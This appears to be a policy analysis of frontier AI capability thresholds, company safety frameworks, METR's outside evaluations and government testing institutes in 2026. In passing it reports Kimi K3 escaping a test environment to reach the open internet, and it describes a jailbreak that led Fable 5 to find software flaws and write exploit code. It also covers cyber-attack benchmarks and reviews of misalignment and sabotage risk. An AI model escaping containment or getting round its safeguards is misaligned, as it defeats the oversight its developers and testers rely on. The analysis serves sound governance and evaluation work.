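Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, came closest to a trigger test in the full sense. It specified evaluations in advance and required them every three months, with a buffer so that a model would trigger the safeguards well before it became dangerous. The company also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

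In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed its own protocol in the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some of the specified tasks without changing the policy, and run some tests without basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The missing elicitation is the most serious of these lapses because outsiders can't easily spot it.

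In its 2024 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic removed the specified evaluations and asked staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. That is a good reason, given how fast benchmarks go out of date, but the change means nobody can check afterwards whether the company ran the test it had promised. In the current policy, Anthropic goes further and concedes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed.

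Version 3.0, in February 2026, also changed what happens after a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. A binding law would remove that problem, and Anthropic suggests in the policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether the arguments are good enough.

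The other two companies have also changed their lists. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions in September 2025 to the threats that need the strictest handling, and in April 2026 the company added a new type of level, called "tracked", in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

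OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The old "Critical" level had covered a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Three months later, the EU's Code of Practice made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. A regulator can therefore bring back a category that a company has deleted from its own framework.

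### Precautions without proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let the company release a model under its standard safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Uncertainty about whether a model had reached a threshold was therefore a reason not to release it under those safeguards. The same reasoning supports acting when a model solves 14 of 40 tasks, because its true success rate might be 50%.

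On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, against misuse for biological and similar weapons and against theft of the model. The company hadn't established that the model crossed the capability threshold for these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but changing a standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion.

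OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, as its models approached that level, it had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. Neither company had to cancel a release, because both had prepared the safeguards beforehand.

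Anthropic had the same difficulty with its tests of AI research capability. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model. It published one for Opus 4.6, in effect carrying out one of the duties attached to the threshold without declaring the threshold crossed.

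According to a news report carried by the broker Webull, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it was acting as though its models could significantly help the relevant attackers obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's decision probably required the largest sacrifice. On 7 August 2026 the company announced it had paused parts of the development of Astra, its next model, after internal tests showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the model had crossed the "critical" cyber threshold. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Test results from an unfinished model can therefore trigger obligations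 for the rest of its development.

### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI-accelerated research more than any other.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A first threshold, for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Acceleration means fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
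| April 2026 | The doubling applies to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

A model can now cross the threshold in two ways. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at double the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even faster progress.

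The April clarification made a large difference. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so models improve ninefold. Doubling the rate means two normal years of progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

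Researchers have to speed up even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that new algorithms depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. To find improvements three times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would need to work nine times as fast. She raises this to roughly ten because the easiest ideas run out first, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

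A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore have been much easier to reach. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a thread about an Anthropic system card (the safety document published with a model) in which heavy users of the model already gave a median estimate of double their normal output. Wunan points out that such estimates tend to be too high. Anthropic says it had always meant AI progress and that the April change only clarified this.

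### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

The most detailed outside scrutiny of these decisions comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. In May 2026 it judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the sample size and question framing of the staff survey behind that conclusion (METR, 2026).

METR's own tests had limits too. In June it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but METR (2026) reported that they were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from Anthropic's answers and the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and had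 ten working days to run a few tests itself.

Anthropic's control over what METR published varied. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it neither did so nor redacted anything. The reviewers had read only the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

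Anthropic gave METR much more information for the November study of research speed. Over 11 weeks, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR didn't request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

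In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. The main published measure, a combined benchmark score, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 when other companies' models were included. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. These numbers alone could not establish whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of twice the earlier rate. The team also relied on other evidence, but the report says Anthropic redacted most of what the team had found most informative.

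Anthropic redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up their AI research. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing them could spread the danger that the threshold is supposed to control. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the conclusion, far more than METR itself thought they should.

Access to the private report revealed one clear problem. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. On the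 40-task suite, this would be like a model averaging 19.7 over repeated runs and its developer reporting only that it had not reached 20.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might well have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

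### The statement of 10 November

METR published both documents on 5 November 2026. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had recently told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, wrote on 6 November that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

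The day before, the company had stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. It's as if a developer whose model solved 18 of the 40 tasks accepted the duties now because it expected its next model to solve 22.

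A forecast gives a company time to prepare, which a test of a finished model can't do. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check, particularly when the evidence is secret. A regulator could rerun the 40 tasks, but it would have no comparable way to check Anthropic's expectations.

The distinction between company and model may also affect whether Anthropic's next risk report needs a full external review. Its policy requires one when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its models has, it's unclear whether the requirement applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decides how to interpret the policy.

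Reaching the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop development, either. At that level, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, which it had already begun by April, and to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development. It has promised to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main rivals have strong safety measures.

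### Early action on the companies' own terms

Developers can fairly claim that this record is better than critics of self-regulation would have predicted. A company trying to avoid its own duties could have waited for proof in 2025, kept developing Astra, or used the uncertainty around METR's figures to insist that it was still below two. Anthropic narrowed its research threshold in July and still declared four months later that the threshold had been met. It also showed METR evidence that no law required it to share, and METR used that evidence to criticise the company publicly. A legislature that had written the research threshold in 2024 would probably have had to amend it several times.

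But each of these decisions depended on the company's consent. METR could publish its finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but it couldn't make Anthropic act on that finding. Under the 2025 rule, a plausible crossing would have been enough to require stronger safeguards. The current policy treats the research threshold as met only "if we determine" that it is. Anthropic made that change two weeks after acknowledging that the threshold was getting harder to rule out. It gave other reasons for the rewrite, and there is no evidence that this difficulty was the motive, but an outside specifier would not have had the same conflict of interest.

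Most of the people who could overrule the decision-makers are also inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk report is adequate. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trust can demand an external review, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

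Developers did face some outside pressure. California can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The risk of investor lawsuits may help explain why the clearest statement about the threshold appeared in a document for investors. But neither law lets an official decide that a developer has crossed its own threshold when the developer hasn't said so.

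A law could add that power and still leave the wording to developers. It could restore the 2025 burden of proof, so that when a qualified evaluator with full access finds it plausible that a model has crossed a threshold, the duties apply until the company shows otherwise. METR's finding about the July models would then have had legal force from 5 November. The finding would have come earlier if the evaluator had been working inside the company in July, when the models were new, instead of starting in mid-August.

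## The staff, budgets and output of government testing institutes

If a law let an outside evaluator's finding trigger duties, someone would have to employ qualified testers long term, as several governments already do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built tests that a law could plausibly use, but it relies on agreements with developers to run them on unreleased models. The EU AI Office can demand access but has far fewer testers. CAISI, the American institute, has little money and has published very little about individual models since June 2026.

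### Staff, money and powers

DSIT, the British department that houses AISI, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff. Burke (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, gives no headcount for CAISI but reports that it gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which puts the British figure near $80 million. The gap will probably widen, because the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

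| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", in Burke's description | 36 in the evaluation unit (July 2026) |
| Money | About $80 million a year, plus the promised £120 million | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Testing record | More than 30 models | More than 40 evaluations by June 2026 | Enforcement powers only since August 2026 |
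| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it |
| Power to restrict a model | Advises the government | None of its own | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

CAISI's total of 40 comes from a secondary source, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). That total isn't comparable with AISI's 30 because an institute can evaluate the same model several times.

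Good testers are expensive. In a 2026 job advert, AISI offered a technical programme manager between £85,000 and £135,000. If 100 technical staff earned the midpoint of that range, their salaries would total £11 million a year, which is more than CAISI's budget. AI companies compete for the same people and can also offer them shares. Small units are especially vulnerable to this competition. The AI Office, for example, would lose about a seventh of its evaluators if five left.

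AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the institute as the "largest and best-funded team" of its kind in the world. The figures for CAISI and the AI Office are consistent with that.

### What the institutes have produced

AISI built Inspect, an open-source platform that lets other testers run the same evaluations in the same way. AISI says it also tests leading systems before release and has more than £15 million in grant funding for research. In the US, NIST lists a paper urging evaluators to state the statistical model behind their results, and an agreement for CAISI to help evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy.

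CAISI's public reports before the halt mostly compared models with one another. In November 2025, for example, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but trailed the leading American models.

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Seven days later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their two main tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, passing several milestones on the way, the last of which is the ability to run any code on the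 target.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable model at hacking among those with downloadable weights. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the last milestone on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it on an average of 20. If a law had used ExploitBench as its trigger test, the result would have depended heavily on the scoring rule. Under a rule that counted only complete attacks, Kimi K3 would have scored zero, and even the best models would have fallen one task short of a 50% threshold.

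The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 took over the network once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given initial access. They also noted that the simulation was too easy because nobody defends the network, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately left a path to the end.

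This is good work for a week. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and they found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. They also acknowledged that Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone and had a wide margin of error.

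The assessment doesn't compare the institutes' results with any score from Moonshot. A regulator would want that comparison, because a developer that reported 16 solved tasks when an institute got 24 from the same model would have to explain the difference.

Such a test could have settled part of a dispute in June 2026. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its Fable 5 model after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. The department disclosed no specific threat. If CAISI had run Fable 5 and its rivals on the same 40 tasks with their safeguards off, it could have checked Anthropic's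 claim, leaving only the question of how much danger to accept.

### The cost of keeping a test current

Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in spring 2026, was the first model to take over the simulated network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AppSec Adventures' summary of the institute's results. By late July, four publicly released closed-weight models had taken over the network, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

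Ten attempts are too few to measure this growth precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% with three successes in ten, and about 35% to 93% with seven. But the average number of steps also rose, so better models are a more likely explanation than luck.

AISI's shorter tasks, which it sorts into four levels of difficulty, have also aged quickly. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them about a year later. A law that set a 50% threshold on those tasks in March 2025 would have covered no model then and at least one a year later.

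Nobody appears to have published the full cost of keeping a trigger test current, but a rough estimate is possible for the invented suite. Suppose a tester needs 100 hours to write each task, have outside hackers check it and measure its difficulty. The 40 live tasks and 40 practice tasks would then take 8,000 hours, and replacing them every six months would require about ten full-time staff. The EU's Code of Practice has four compulsory risks, so covering them all would require about 40 people if the others took as much work. That is more than the AI Office's whole evaluation unit, and the estimate doesn't include testing any models.

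Running a suite of 40 tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, uses up to 10 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is $50,000 per model, or $1.5 million a year for 30 models. Four such suites would cost $6 million a year in tokens, and 40 writers at $150,000 each would cost another $6 million. The $12 million total is more than CAISI's annual budget but only about 15% of AISI's.

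These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some biological tests might need fewer tokens but require laboratory work, which costs far more. If the writing time and the token price were both halved, the bill would still be $6 million, more than half of CAISI's entire budget.

Testers also have to keep the model contained. Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet during third-party tests, according to a letter from Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) to the Commerce Department. An institute that tests a model's hacking skills with the model's safeguards off therefore needs security staff as well as task writers.

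The two institutes use a technique that could make replacing tasks less disruptive. They combine results from several benchmarks using a method based on *item response theory*, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, and puts them on one scale. On the institutes' scale, gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance would rise to about 91%.

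An agency could use this method to find which score on a harder suite corresponds to 20 on the old one. The calculation works best if a single skill explains most of the results. It could be misleading if the new suite had more network intrusion tasks and fewer software flaw tasks, because some models are much better at one than the other.

### Dependence on companies and politicians

Once an open-weight model's weights are public, AISI and CAISI can test it without the developer's permission. AISI planned to run its own hacking tests on Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot published the weights. The institutes need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased closed model, and to get a version of it that doesn't refuse hacking requests. A voluntary system therefore gives them the most reliable access to models that anyone can download, which are often foreign and usually a little behind the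 best.

Companies have cooperated so far, partly because a test result doesn't automatically trigger duties. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing models with CAISI if what they share can lead to enforcement, and it advises against basing review thresholds on what they volunteer. The institutes' good record with voluntary access is therefore weak evidence that they could run a trigger test with voluntary access. Under a mandatory test, a developer that expected its model to solve 22 tasks would have a reason to withhold the model until it was forced to share it.

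Free computing power can also make an institute dependent on developers. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits are useful for research on detecting diseases. A testing institute that relied on such credits would have trouble replacing them if a developer disliked its findings and didn't renew them.

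The institutes also depend on the governments that fund them. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute had also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

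Burnham could use the letter to support his call for an international agreement, so it is a weak test of whether AISI could publish a finding that its government disliked. AISI tells job applicants that it has "direct lines" to the prime minister's office, which gives it influence but also makes it easy to overrule.

### The order to stop publishing

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, but the government's priorities later changed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it broadly similar responsibilities, while promising that standards would no longer limit innovators, according to ExecutiveGov.

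The Wall Street Journal reported the halt to CAISI's publications on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. They described growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

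Members of both parties objected. In a 30 June letter, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish (reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and had let CAISI warn American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

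The pause wasn't total. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report, and the institutes updated it on 12 August, but it covered only hacking. In his letter of 13 August, Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study them and publish as appropriate under the administration's AI Action Plan. By 8 November, Burke was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

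So the June pause seems to have lasted at least five months, with one known exception, a report showing a Chinese model well behind its American rivals. A single case can't establish that CAISI is allowed to publish only convenient results, but outsiders would have no way to tell if that were true.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost the job in April 2026 after four days, and Khanna writes that many people blame the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since then.

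The centre has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told Burke anonymously that the White House has also asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others told Burke that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

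### CAISI or the security agencies

The executive order of June 2026 made the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber-defence agency, CISA, responsible for the classified cyber benchmark. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Commerce Department has only a consultative role in developing it, and thinks the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

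The best argument for the NSA is its knowledge of how foreign states break into networks. Its staff could build tasks around unpublished software flaws and keep the tasks secret. CAISI's most detailed public result on Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench, whose tasks any developer can train a model on. Even Budd, who wants CAISI to publish again, praises the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and asks that the two work together.

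That expertise doesn't extend to every capability a law might cover. The NSA isn't an obvious place to test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen or automate AI research. An agency that uses unpublished flaws for its own spying may also hesitate to include the best ones in a test, because that would expose them to the model and perhaps to its developer.

The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to lead. CAISI would review the models, CISA would contribute information about threats, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The Council argues that a civilian body working under public agreements is more transparent than a classified process, and that companies can't plan for a standard that is kept secret.

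The transparency argument for CAISI was stronger before June. Khanna cites reports that CAISI has halted its assessments and removed documentation about its testing agreements. If CAISI tests in private and answers informally to the White House, it's not much more open than the NSA. It also has no permanent director and little money. The Atlantic Council accepts that CAISI would have to expand before it could lead. CAISI would also need protection for its findings. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may struggle to stop a president from dismissing the director, but it could still require CAISI to publish a summary of every result within, say, 60 days.

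Congress could also split the work by subject. The NSA could write the secret hacking tasks, and CAISI could check that those tasks matched a public description of the skills tested. CAISI could also run the tests for other dangers. This would use the NSA's knowledge without letting it define the whole category of regulated models.

### What a regulator can contract out

The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes an outside check by federally funded research centres, non-profit bodies that work mainly for the government. Its candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

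These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable.

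The proposal deals with conflicts of interest better than the FRONTIER Act, under which each developer hires its own verifier. But the centres would depend on the Defense Department, which would designate them and already pays for much of their work. The NSA is part of that department, so a centre might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was wrong. A sponsor outside the department would make the check more independent.

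A regulator can buy a lot from centres like these, including new tasks, secure computers and routine test runs. Some of the work has to stay with its own staff:

- choosing the threshold and defending it in court
- getting the real model from the developer, with refusals switched off
- holding the live tasks and ordering new ones when they leak or become too easy
- checking whether better elicitation would raise a reported score

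The last of these takes the most skill. Suppose a contractor reports that a model solved 18 of the 40 tasks. The regulator's testers should examine the 22 failures, work out whether better prompts or tools would have helped, and then rerun all 40 tasks with the improved setup. Rerunning only the failures would give the model a second attempt at them, which could raise its score by luck. At the assumed token price, a full rerun with five attempts per task would cost about $50,000. Even CAISI could afford that for a few models near the threshold, but it would also need to retain staff who know which prompts to try.

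## A case report on secrecy: the classified US benchmark of 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided to build its own secret test to identify AI models with dangerous hacking skills. The test is supposed to determine which models are "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409. Six months later, the public does not know the test's tasks or threshold, and the government has withheld even the seven-page document that explains how companies take part.

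### The order of 2 June

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold at which a model becomes covered. In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get it early. According to the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before release to those partners, not before public release. If the partners then had the model for two weeks before the public did, the government's access could begin 44 days before public release.

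Under the order, the NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. This provision follows a sentence about the threshold, so it could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides which models meet it, or both. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

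Section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so on paper a positive result leads to an invitation that the company can decline. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that thinks its result is wrong can't use the order to challenge it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had the company's strongest safeguards so far. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions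 for everyone.

Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards.

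Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained what the jailbreak did. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the Amazon report, also thought the government had overreacted to it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

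Nobody has shown that the withdrawal rested on an agreed test, and the classified benchmark wasn't due until 1 August. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. He said CAISI makes such assessments for the department, but he gave no score or threshold in the testimony that S&P Global (2026) reported. Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and Kessler said they didn't need to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded at the time that the government had used no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

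Anonymous accounts of what happened before the withdrawal are hard to reconcile. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back. If the two sides had agreed on a test, they could at least have based their arguments on the same score.

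The legal basis was unclear too. The department did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such private letters about sales of chip technology to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Most export-control decisions are exempt from the usual public procedures, but in a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires before controlling an emerging technology.

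The models' return didn't depend on a test score either. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 after his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic, which had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, restored access on 1 July.

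None of this changed what the underlying model could do. If officials had run the invented suite of 40 computer-security tasks with refusals switched off, Fable 5 would have scored about the same on 12 June as on 1 July. The dispute was about how well the safeguards worked and who could get access, which a capability test does not measure.

A government that wants to act on jailbreaks needs a separate test for them, and Anthropic acknowledges that no agreed standard exists. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

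### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and announced that the limited preview was "at their request". DW reported that the company also said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

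OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. A White House official disputed that the administration had approved the launch, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### A finished framework that stayed private

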